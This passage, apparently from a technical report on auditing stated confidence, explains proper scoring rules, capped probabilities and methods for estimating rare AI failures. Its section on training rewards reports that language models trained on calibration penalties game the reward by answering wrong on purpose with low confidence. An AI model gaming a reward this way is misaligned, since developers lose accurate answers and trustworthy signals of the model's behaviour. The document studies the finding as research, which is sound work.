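Each additional nine in the stated probability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, adds about 2.3 nats (the natural logarithm of 10) to the penalty for a false claim. A single false claim at 100 percent has an infinite penalty, which no number of true claims can offset.

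The log penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a source gets the best average score by stating its real probabilities. To see why, suppose a share e of a source's claims are false and it states an error rate of s for all of them. The average penalty is

−(1 − e) × ln(1 − s) − e × ln s

As s rises, the penalty changes at the rate (1 − e)/(1 − s) − e/s, which is negative when s is below e, zero when s equals e, and positive when s is above e. The penalty is therefore lowest when the stated error rate equals the actual one. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) give this proof in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, along with a similar one for the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. Simple accuracy, by contrast, gives a forecaster no reason to report honest probabilities, as Paleka and colleagues note, because a right answer counts the same at 51 percent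 as at 99.9 percent.

### The break-even error rate

A source that raises its stated confidence from 99 to 99.9 percent gains ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.009 nats, on each true claim and loses ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.3 nats, on each false one. The change therefore improves its total score only if fewer than about 1 claim in 255 is false.

| Change in stated confidence | Gain per true claim | Extra cost per false claim | Pays if fewer are false than |
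|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | 0.095 | 2.3 | 1 in 25 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.0090 | 2.3 | 1 in 255 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.00090 | 2.3 | 1 in 2,560 |

One in 255 is an error rate of 0.39 percent, almost four times the rate that 99.9 percent confidence implies. A source that can choose only between 99 and 99.9 percent should therefore choose 99.9 even when it errs three times as often as that figure implies. An auditor who uses the log penalty with a coarse scale should expect some overconfidence of this kind, even from a source that knows its error rate exactly.

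### A thousand claims with five errors

Suppose a source makes 1,000 claims with the same stated confidence, and five are false. The table shows the total log penalty for different stated confidences. The last column gives the Brier score, which is (1 − p)² for a true claim stated with confidence p and p² for a false one.

| Stated confidence | Total log penalty | Total Brier score |
|---|---|---|
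| 95% | 66.0 | 7.00 |
| 99% | 33.0 | 5.00 |
| 99.5% | 31.5 | 4.98 |
| 99.9% | 35.5 | 4.99 |
| 99.99% | 46.2 | 5.00 |
| 99.9999% | 69.1 | 5.00 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.00 |

Both scores are best at a stated confidence of 99.5 percent, which matches the actual error rate of 0.5 percent. Lowering the stated error rate from 0.5 percent to one in a million more than doubles the log penalty but raises the Brier score by half a percent. A source that states 99 percent confidence gets the same Brier score as one that claims complete certainty, because the actual error rate lies halfway between their stated error rates of 1 and 0 percent.

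The log score also penalizes underconfidence severely. A source that states 95 percent scores almost as badly as one that states 99.9999 percent, because it incurs a small extra penalty on each of the 995 true claims.

The excess over the lowest possible penalty is a standard quantity called relative entropy. Per claim, on average, it is

e × ln(e/s) + (1 − e) × ln((1 − e)/(1 − s))

With an actual rate of 0.005 and a stated rate of 0.001, this gives 0.0041 nats per claim, or 4.1 per 1,000, which is the difference between 35.5 and 31.5 before rounding. When both rates are small, the formula is close to s × (R ln R − R + 1), where R is the error ratio. The cost per expected error then depends only on the error ratio:

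| Error ratio | Excess log penalty per expected error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 100 | 362 |

This makes the log penalty well suited to use alongside the error ratio. The e-values of the sequential test described earlier are exponentiated sums of differences in log penalty. The Brier score's excess is (e − s)² per claim, so it depends on the difference between the two rates and is almost zero near certainty.

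A low total penalty does not show that a source is calibrated. A source that makes 1,000 claims at 99 percent and gets ten wrong is perfectly calibrated, and its total penalty is 56.0. A source that makes 1,000 claims at 99.99 percent and gets one wrong has made ten times as many errors as expected, yet its total penalty is only 9.3. The second source may have had easier claims. An auditor who uses the penalty to rank sources must therefore score them on the same claims.

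An auditor can test calibration by comparing a source's total log penalty with the total its stated confidences imply. For the previous section's sample of 6,500 claims, a calibrated source would average 33.7 nats, with a standard deviation of about 13. The even result, with too many errors at every level, gives 71.5 nats, which is 2.9 standard deviations above that average. The top-heavy result, with its excess errors at 99.99 percent, gives 48.8 nats, only 1.1 standard deviations above. The test doesn't reveal the top-heavy problem because the log penalty for an error at 99.99 percent is only about twice the penalty for one at 99 percent.

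### The dispute over squared error

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that forecasters should abandon the Brier score. In one example, an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000. The Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above a forecast of 1 in 400, although zero means the event is impossible and 1 in 400 is a reasonable estimate of a very small number. The same happens when the true probability is 1 in 10 and the forecasts are zero and 1 in 4. Jewson recommends using the likelihood instead, which is the probability that the forecasts gave to everything that happened. It ranks forecasts in the same order as the total log penalty.

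Jewson admits that this is an appeal to intuition, not a mathematical proof. The Brier score is proper, so it still ranks the true probability above both wrong forecasts. The dispute is about which wrong forecast is worse, which depends on how people use the forecast. Someone who cancels a trip only if the chance of a storm exceeds 10 percent will act the same way on zero as on 1 in 400. An insurer who sets premiums from the forecast would charge nothing at zero and eventually go bankrupt. Jewson deliberately limits the argument to users who do not know in advance which decisions they will face, and for them a score that barely penalizes a wrong forecast of zero is a poor choice.

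Serafini and colleagues are more moderate. They suggest that the log penalty may suit alarm systems, where false reassurance can lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may suit tasks where overconfidence is less dangerous. Their example uses a true probability of 0.001, comparable to estimates of the chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. On average, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. The log penalty compares forecasts by their ratio, and its average for a forecast of zero is infinite.

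With little data, the choice between the two scores may hardly matter. Serafini and colleagues also compared forecasts of 0.001 and 0.00033 for 10,000 map cells, using 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference in score. Both scores favoured the higher forecast if earthquakes occurred in more than 12 cells and the lower one if they occurred in fewer than two. For most counts in between, neither score could distinguish the two forecasts, although one was three times the other.

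An improper score does much more damage. Earthquake researchers had ranked forecasts with a gambling score, in which forecasters win or lose points depending on how their probabilities compare with those of other forecasters. Serafini and colleagues tested a version that scores each forecast against a reference forecast of 0.005. Even when the true probability was 0.001, this version favored the forecast of 0.00033 about a third of the time and the correct one less than once in 10,000 times. Because the reference was too high, it gave an advantage to forecasts that were too low.

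Paleka and colleagues describe a problem with averaging Brier scores, where lower is better, over mixed questions. Suppose a test has 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions averages 0.125. A second forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but improves the Brier score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1 and wins. The second forecaster also wins under the log score, but by a smaller margin. If the improvement comes from calibrated forecasts of about 82 and 18 percent, the first forecaster averages 0.347 and the second 0.338. An auditor interested in rare events should therefore score them separately under either rule. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together, because each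 has problems.

### Bounded scores

The strongest argument against the log penalty is that it can punish a source heavily for a grader's mistake. Suppose three sources make the same 1,000 claims, all of them true, and the grader wrongly marks one as false. A source that gave every claim a probability of 99.9 percent gets a total penalty of 7.9. One that gave 99.9999 percent gets 13.8, although it was closer to the truth on every claim. One that gave 100 percent gets an infinite penalty. Under the Brier score, the same mistake adds about one point to each source's total penalty.

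The log and Brier scores belong to a larger family, which Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) use in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* to evaluate AI agents that update their probability of success during a task. Each score in the family is a weighted sum over imaginary users. A user with threshold t acts on a claim if its stated confidence is above t. Such a user loses t by acting on a false claim and 1 − t by failing to act on a true one. The weight on each threshold is

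t^(α − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1)

The Brier score has α = β = 1 and weights all thresholds equally. The log penalty is the limit as α and β approach zero, where the weight concentrates on the thresholds of users who need near certainty before acting or who act on almost any chance. This difference in weighting explains why the two scores differ on rare events.

The penalty for a false claim stays finite as long as β is above zero. Raghu and colleagues include a bounded, asymmetric score with α = 2 and β = 4. Its weight peaks at a threshold of 25 percent and almost vanishes above 99 percent, so it would be a bad choice for near-certain claims. With α = 1 and β = 1/2, the weight instead increases towards certainty. After multiplication by 1.5, the penalties for a stated error rate s are

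- s^1.5 for a true claim
- 2 − 3 × s^0.5 + s^1.5 for a false claim

This score is strictly proper, and its penalty never exceeds 2. The next table shows how far each score rises above its minimum for the 1,000 claims with five errors when the stated confidence is too high.

| Stated confidence | Log penalty | Bounded asymmetric score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | +13% | +2.8% | +0.3% |
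| 99.99% | +47% | +6.0% | +0.5% |
| 99.9999% | +119% | +7.4% | +0.5% |
| 100% | Infinite | +7.6% | +0.5% |

The bounded score is much more sensitive to overconfidence than the Brier score, and no single grading mistake can dominate it. But it barely distinguishes 99.99 percent from 100, so it can't replace the log penalty where that difference matters and the grading is reliable.

### Samples without errors

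The log penalty has a serious weakness in small audits. If a sample contains no errors, the source with the highest stated confidence always has the lowest penalty, even if that confidence is unjustified.

Suppose two sources give the same answers to 100 independent questions and are wrong 1 percent of the time. One states 99 percent confidence in each answer and the other states 99.99 percent.

| Errors in 100 claims | Probability | Penalty at 99% | Penalty at 99.99% |
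|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 37% | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 18% | 10.2 | 18.4 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 14.8 or more | 27.6 or more |

The calibrated source scores 3.6 nats better on average, so the score is working as intended. But the overconfident source scores better in 37 percent of audits. With 299 claims, the sample size behind the zero-error bound, that share falls to 5 percent.

Competition gives sources that care only about coming first a reason to exaggerate their confidence, even though doing so worsens their average score. Suppose 20 sources each state 99.99 percent but are wrong 1 percent of the time. If each answers a different sample of 100 questions, about seven will make no errors and will rank above every calibrated source. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had arranged the answers to maximise the chance of winning.

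They also show that related questions can have the same effect in large samples. In their example, a hidden coin toss decides whether a second coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of two-thirds, another always says one-third, and a calibrated one always says one-half. Over a long series of tosses, the forecaster who guessed the hidden toss correctly has an average penalty of 0.64, the calibrated one 0.69 and the other 0.87. More tosses make it more certain that the calibrated forecaster will not have the lowest average penalty. The remedy is to test sources on several periods or topics that do not depend on the same hidden event.

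An auditor can also report how much one more error would change the scores. In an error-free sample of 100 claims, the source that states 99 percent trails its rival, which states 99.99 percent, by about one nat. An error on the next claim would lower the first source's score by 4.6 nats and the rival's by 9.2, reversing the ranking. If one more error would reverse a ranking, the ranking is weak evidence.

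### Capping probabilities

To avoid infinite penalties, auditors and developers often cap probabilities. The details matter, because two methods that look alike create different incentives.

The first method limits the stated confidence itself, for example to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, and then calculates the penalty. A source that states 100 percent gets the same penalties as one that states 99.9, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The score is therefore still proper, but no longer strictly proper, because all confidences above the cap are scored the same.

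The second method puts a floor only under the probability of the actual outcome. This caps the penalty for a false claim, but a true claim at 100 percent still receives no penalty. In their paper on *ALPHABET*, a method for training AI forecasters, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that this makes the score improper. With a floor of 0.001, the penalty for a false claim is 6.9 nats at 99.9 percent confidence or higher. A source with an actual error rate of 0.05 percent therefore receives the same penalty for its errors whether it states 99.95 percent or 100 percent, but stating 100 percent also avoids the small penalty on its true claims.

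A floor of one in 1,000 also distorts the scores of sources whose error rates are above the floor. A source that is wrong 0.2 percent of the time receives an average penalty of 14.4 nats per 1,000 claims if it honestly states 99.8 percent, but 13.8 if it claims certainty. Stating the true probability earns a lower penalty only when the error rate is above about 0.27 percent, or roughly e (2.718) times the floor. The floor therefore rewards false certainty on the claims that an audit at 99.9 percent is meant to test.

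When some questions are graded wrongly, cautious forecasts can score better even without a cap. Paleka and colleagues consider questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a grader that reverses each result with probability h. A forecaster who knows every true probability then lowers the average log penalty by keeping all forecasts between t and 1 − t, where t = 2h/(1 + 2h). If 1 percent of grades are wrong, the best limits are about 2 and 98 percent. They lower the penalty by only 0.0002 nats per question, because few of these questions have extreme probabilities.

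The improvement is much larger for near-certain claims. If a source is wrong 0.1 percent of the time and the grader reverses 1 percent of results, honestly stating 99.9 percent gives an average penalty of 76.8 nats per 1,000 claims. Stating 99 percent would reduce the penalty to 60.5.

If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, there is a better solution than a cap. As in the section on grading, let a be the chance that the grader marks a true claim false and b the chance that it passes a false one. The auditor converts the stated error rate s into the probability that the grader will mark the claim false,

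s × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × a

and calculates the log penalty from that. A source then does best by stating its actual error rate, as long as a and b add up to less than 1. The penalty also has a natural limit: if a is 0.001 and b is zero, a claim at 100 percent that the grader marks false costs 6.9 nats. The method depends on good estimates of a and b. If a is higher than the auditor believes, sources will again gain by understating their confidence.

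An auditor who reports capped scores should say which method and limit they used, how many claims were beyond it, and how many of those were false. They should also show the result for at least one other limit, because the limit can determine the score. For the 1,000 claims with five errors, a source that states 99.9999 percent has a total penalty of 35.5 if the cap is 99.9 percent, 46.2 if it is 99.99 percent, and 69.1 without a cap. The lowest cap gives it the same score as a source that stated 99.9 percent.

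### Scoring rules as training rewards

Developers also use scoring rules to train language models to state better confidences. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is the negative of a proper penalty, the model should learn to state its real probability of being right.

In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on trivia questions. The model gave an answer, then stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward depended only on the confidence, so the training did not reward the model for changing its answers. Expected calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63 percent. Before training, the model mostly gave confidences of 8 or more, and afterwards it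 used a wider range, including low values. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. Calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 0.29 on common-sense questions.

This kind of training cannot teach a model to distinguish 99 from 99.9 percent, because the scale has no step between 9, which means 90 percent, and 10. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe limiting the confidence to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent (their printed formula omits the limit for wrong answers given with full confidence). With these limits, moving from 9 to 10 gains 0.10 nats on a right answer and loses 4.6 on a wrong one. A perfectly trained model would therefore give a confidence of 10 whenever fewer than about 1 in 45 of its answers were wrong. An auditor who took a 10 to mean 99.9 percent could find an error ratio of about 20 even in that model.

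When the reward also influences the answers, a model can become perfectly calibrated by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by combining a reward of 1 for a correct answer with a Brier penalty. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly and states it honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which is more than the zero it would get for a deliberate mistake. With the log penalty instead, the average reward is negative when p is below about 0.65, so the model would get a higher reward on hard questions by making deliberate mistakes.

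On questions that require combining several documents, their method had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1 and 63.0 percent. On unfamiliar tasks, their method's calibration error was lower (0.21, compared with 0.46) but still high.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared many such rewards in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* and found that models do exploit this loophole. When the reward was only a log or Brier penalty, the accuracy of a small Qwen model fell to almost zero on all four data sets. Adding a reward of 1 for correct answers did not always offset the log penalty. On document questions with some of the sources removed, accuracy with this combined reward was 20 percent on the easy questions and 2 percent on the hard ones,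 compared with 63 and 21 percent with a reward for correctness alone.

Reducing the log penalty to about a fifth of its size restored the accuracy. In theory, training then rewards deliberate mistakes only when the chance of success is below about 1.3 percent. Tan and colleagues suggest limiting confidence to between 0.5 and 99.5 percent to remove even that incentive, but training under this limit would not reward a model for distinguishing between confidences above 99.5 percent.

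A safe reward can leave the penalty for confident errors unlimited, although Damani and colleagues' argument might suggest otherwise. One reward that Tan and colleagues tested gives c for a correct answer with confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The penalty for a false claim grows without limit as c approaches 1, yet a more accurate honest model always receives a higher reward. The ordinary log reward has a loophole because its penalty for a right answer with very low confidence is unlimited. The new reward removes that penalty but keeps the one for confident errors, which matters most for near-certain claims. In practice, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training on three data sets, but it was much lower on the fourth, a set of difficult mathematics problems (33 instead of 53 percent on the easy ones).

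In Tan and colleagues' plots for one mathematics data set, models trained with this reward or with Damani and colleagues' reward were well calibrated, while models trained only for correctness were overconfident. Both these plots and Damani and colleagues' calibration error use ten equal bins, so neither shows whether a model's claims at 99.9 percent are reliable.

The training procedure can also distort a proper reward. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, samples several responses to the same question and compares their rewards. Its standard version divides the differences by their standard deviation within the group. Ye and colleagues prove that, for large groups, this is equivalent to dividing each outcome's probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome and training the model towards the adjusted probabilities.

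Dividing rewards by their spread can have a very large effect near certainty. Suppose a claim has a 99 percent chance of being true, and half of a model's responses state 98 percent and half state 99.5 percent. Under the log score, the rewards are about 91 times as spread out if the claim is false as if it is true. Dividing by the spread therefore reduces the weight of the false outcome relative to the true one by a factor of about 91, and the training step pushes the model towards odds of about 9,000 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. The push changes as the model's responses change, so these odds do not predict where training will end.

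Ye and colleagues tested the effect by training a forecasting model with and without the division, using both log and Brier rewards. With the division, the forecasts became too extreme and both scores steadily worsened during training. The model's top choice was still right about as often, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem.

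## Estimating probabilities too small to count

Error counts and scoring rules both require observed outcomes. If a developer claims that a system fails one time in a million, an auditor using the zero-error bound needs about three million trials without a failure to support the claim. An auditor who cannot run that many has to estimate the probability another way and compare the estimate with the developer's figure.

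The auditor can make failures artificially common, divide the path to failure into stages, extend a curve fitted to milder cases, or multiply the probabilities of everything that has to go wrong. These methods need far fewer trials than counting because they replace the missing data with an assumption.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a program makes six independent decisions, each wrong with probability 0.1, and causes a disaster only if all six are wrong. The chance of a disaster on each run is 0.1^6, or one in a million, so 10,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly contain none.

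With importance sampling, the auditor runs an altered version of the program that gets each decision wrong half the time. All six are then wrong in one run out of 64, so 10,000 runs contain about 156 disasters. Each of these is (0.1/0.5)^6 = 0.000064 times as likely in the original program, so the auditor counts it as 0.000064 of a disaster:

156 × 0.000064 / 10,000 = 0.000001

With 156 disasters, the standard error is about 8 percent. Ordinary counting would need 156 million runs for the same precision. In general, the method weights each run that ends in the event by its probability in the original system divided by its probability in the altered one. The correction for unequal sampling of claims works the same way.

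The altered system has to make every important route to the event common. Suppose the program also causes a disaster when it misreads its instructions, which happens one time in a million in both the original and altered versions, so the actual probability is now two in a million. In 99 audits out of 100, the 10,000 runs contain no misreading, and the auditor reports one in a million with an apparent error of 8 percent. In the remaining audit, a single misreading with a weight of 1 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. Averaged over many audits, the estimates come to the correct two in a million, even though each individual estimate is wrong.

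Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use this principle to estimate how often a language model gives a rare output to a fixed prompt. They sample from an altered copy of the model that produces the output more often, then reweight each sample by its probability under the original. They warn that the effective sample size, a common check on the weights, can be high even when the samples miss entire ways the event can happen. In the example above, all 156 disasters have equal weight, so this check would not reveal a problem.

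Their events had probabilities as low as one in a billion. At that probability, plain counting would take about 100 billion runs to reach a 10 percent error. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment somewhere in the output. For these, the model's next-word probabilities give a precise reference value even if the word never appears. For events rarer than one in ten million, on average 95 percent of the estimates for the smaller of two models fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference, using only 128 samples each. An auditor estimating how often an agent will delete a database has no such reference value.

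### Multilevel splitting

Splitting works when the auditor can measure how close a run has come to failure. Suppose that one run in ten reaches a first danger level, one in ten of those goes on to a second, and so on up to failure at the sixth. The probability of failure is the product of these conditional probabilities:

P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(level 6 given level 5) = 0.1^6

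At each level, the auditor discards the runs that fell short, copies the others, and lets the copies continue with fresh random variation. If 1,000 runs start at each level and the copies vary enough to be treated as independent, 6,000 runs give a standard error of about 23 percent, while direct counting would need about 18 million runs to match it.

Small biases in the fractions multiply too. If each fraction comes out at 8 percent instead of 10, the final estimate is about a quarter of the correct value. The method also needs a useful measure of danger. Yang and colleagues point out that an event such as an agent deleting important data either happens or doesn't, and that a score for near misses would have to be informative before the event ever occurs. If a system fails suddenly from an apparently safe state, the method has no intermediate levels to use.

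### Extrapolation from the observed tail

An auditor can also fit a curve to the most extreme results seen so far and extend it to estimate the probability of more extreme ones. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose 1 percent of runs score above 20 on some measure of danger, 0.1 percent score above 30, and failure means scoring above 60. An exponential curve fitted to those two figures gives a failure probability of 1 in a million, while a power law fitted to them gives about 1 in 50,000.

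| Assumed shape of the tail | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1 in 27 million |
| Exponential (every 10 points cut the frequency tenfold) | 1 in 1 million |
| Power law (every 50 percent rise in score cuts it tenfold) | 1 in 51,000 |

All three curves match both observations exactly, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than 500. More data at scores of 20 and 30 would not show which curve is right. The auditor needs results from scores beyond that range, or a theoretical reason to expect one shape.

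### Tests with known answers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several methods on events they could still count. They fed random inputs, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code, to three small language models with one, two and four layers. Each model always chose the next token (a word or piece of a word) that it scored highest. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a given token.

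To find the true frequencies, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each of eight types of input. They picked tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling with that budget would usually find no cases of the chosen token.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, with inputs chosen to favour the target token. The other two extrapolated from numbers inside the model. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, split the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combined the first part from each run with the second part from every other run. This can turn 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated quantities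 can still depend on each other.

The two importance-sampling methods did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Of the top two, the method that treated each input position separately did better on the smaller models, while the one that took account of the whole input did better on the larger models, where combinations of tokens matter more.

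This ranking may not hold for other systems. Importance sampling has to find examples of the event, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random immediately gives the probability of that code.

#### When underestimates cost more

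The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This is a proper scoring rule that depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. But it is infinite when the estimate is zero, and several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula. They fitted that formula to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have in practice.

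Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace it with a penalty that stays finite:

∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = q

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the formula penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalizes both about equally, and above 1.5 it penalizes underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's penalty. Parulekar and Liu also rescale the result so that the same relative error gets about the same penalty for rare and very rare events. The table shows the rescaled penalties, ignoring ε.

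| Estimate | Penalty with α = 1.5 | Penalty with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 20 times too high | 5.39 | 2.05 |

A method whose estimates are 10 times too low half the time and 10 times too high the other half would have an average penalty of 2.96 with α = 1.5 and 4.05 with α = 2. A method whose estimates are always 20 times too high would have a penalty of 5.39 with α = 1.5 and 2.05 with α = 2, so the choice of α changes which method scores better.

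Parulekar and Liu found this reversal on Wu and Hilton's test. They introduced a splitting method that works on the model's internal state and measures how close the target token comes to having the highest score. With α = 1.5, splitting beat all earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens.

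An auditor deciding whether a system is safe to release will usually prefer a method that errs on the high side. But an overestimate isn't evidence that a developer's stated probability is too low, so an auditor who wants to show that the developer is overconfident needs a method that is accurate or errs on the low side.

The splitting method also makes an assumption about the tail, because it draws internal states from a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs. Some of those states may not correspond to any possible input. When Parulekar and Liu replaced their heavy-tailed distribution with a bell curve during tuning, the typical penalty was about five times as high. They describe the method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety.

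Even the reference values were imprecise for the smallest probabilities. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency has a relative standard error of about 48 percent.

### From small tests to large deployments

A developer may care less about the average risk of a query than about the risk of the worst query among the many that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this worst-query risk from small tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's reply will show a given behaviour, such as giving harmful instructions. This probability can be above zero even if no reply in the test shows the behaviour.

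Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.03 percent and the worst in 1,000 has 1.8 percent. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −8 and −4. If every tenfold increase in queries continues to halve the logarithm, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of e^−2, or 14 percent, and the worst in 100,000 will have e^−1, or 37 percent. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

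They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. In the tests for harmful instructions, 72 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, the share was 86 percent. The average error over all these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

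The forecasts from the method that used only the tail were too low 34 percent of the time. A comparison method, which fitted a bell curve to a transformed version of all the probabilities, was too low 72 percent of the time. In forecasting how many queries would exceed a given danger level, the comparison method was off by an average of three to four orders of magnitude, compared with less than one for the tail method.

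Many small risks can also add up when no single query is dangerous. If 500,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent.

The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the later queries came from the same source as the test queries. The assumption of a shared source would not hold if users adapted their prompts to the model. Jones and colleagues expect the line could extend to billions of queries, but they could not check this.

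All these methods have been validated only where researchers could also get the answer another way, usually by brute force. An auditor can run the same kind of check on the system being audited, for example by estimating the probability of a one in 100,000 event from 1,000 runs and then counting how often it occurs in several million. Agreement between the two would show that the method's assumptions hold down to that level, but a claim of one in a billion would still depend on them holding for another four orders of magnitude.

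### Multiplied probabilities and shared causes

Engineers often calculate very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. If a system has three safeguards that each fail 1 percent of the time, and an accident requires all three to fail, the calculated probability is 0.01^3, or one in a million. This result is correct only if the safeguards fail independently.

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a single cause, such as a power cut, disables all three safeguards. The probability of an accident is then at least one in 1,000, a thousand times the calculated figure. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this, because the 1 percent failure rate can already include failures caused by power cuts.

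The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities, as splitting does. The first safeguard fails 1 percent of the time, including failures caused by power cuts. When it has failed, the second fails about 11 percent of the time, and when both have failed, the third fails about 93 percent of the time. The product is one in 1,000.

An auditor therefore has to test the safeguards together. In 3,000 joint tests, two particular safeguards would both fail about 0.3 times on average if they were independent, and about three times if they had the shared cause. But even if all the safeguards never fail together in those 3,000 tests, the result rules out only shared causes more frequent than one in 1,000. To support the one-in-a-million claim by testing alone, the auditor would again need about three million joint tests.

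Shared causes account for two of the ten most likely ways to lose the vehicle and crew that Hamlin, Canga and colleagues list in the *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. Both are failures of several similar units, one in the electrical power system, at 1 in 5,510 flights, and one in the auxiliary power units, at 1 in 7,350.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Any calculated probability depends on the calculation being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the calculated number. They write the actual probability of an event as

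P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The second part of the formula is then one in a million, so the reader's probability should be about 1,000 times the report's. With the same two assumptions, larger probabilities hardly change:

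| Calculated probability | Probability allowing for a flaw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 2.0 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. In a sample they cite from two leading journals, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. Long calculations add risk. If each of 30 steps has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent.

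The model behind a calculation can also be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of four to eight megatons. The yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

A flaw could also mean that the true probability is lower, but a figure of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by far more. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that the argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove it harmless. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. The argument still allows tiny probabilities in cases such as lotteries, whose operators understand the mechanism well.

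The more serious difficulty is that the probability of a flaw is hard to estimate, and the probability of the event given a flaw is harder still. If the first could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and the second anywhere from one in a million to one in 100, their product ranges from one in 10 billion to one in 10,000. An auditor can use the argument to show that a report's figure is poorly supported, but not to determine what should replace it.

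Ord and colleagues accept this and work backwards from an acceptable number of expected deaths. If a particle collider could destroy the Earth, and society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They say nobody should assume a value that low without a supporting argument.

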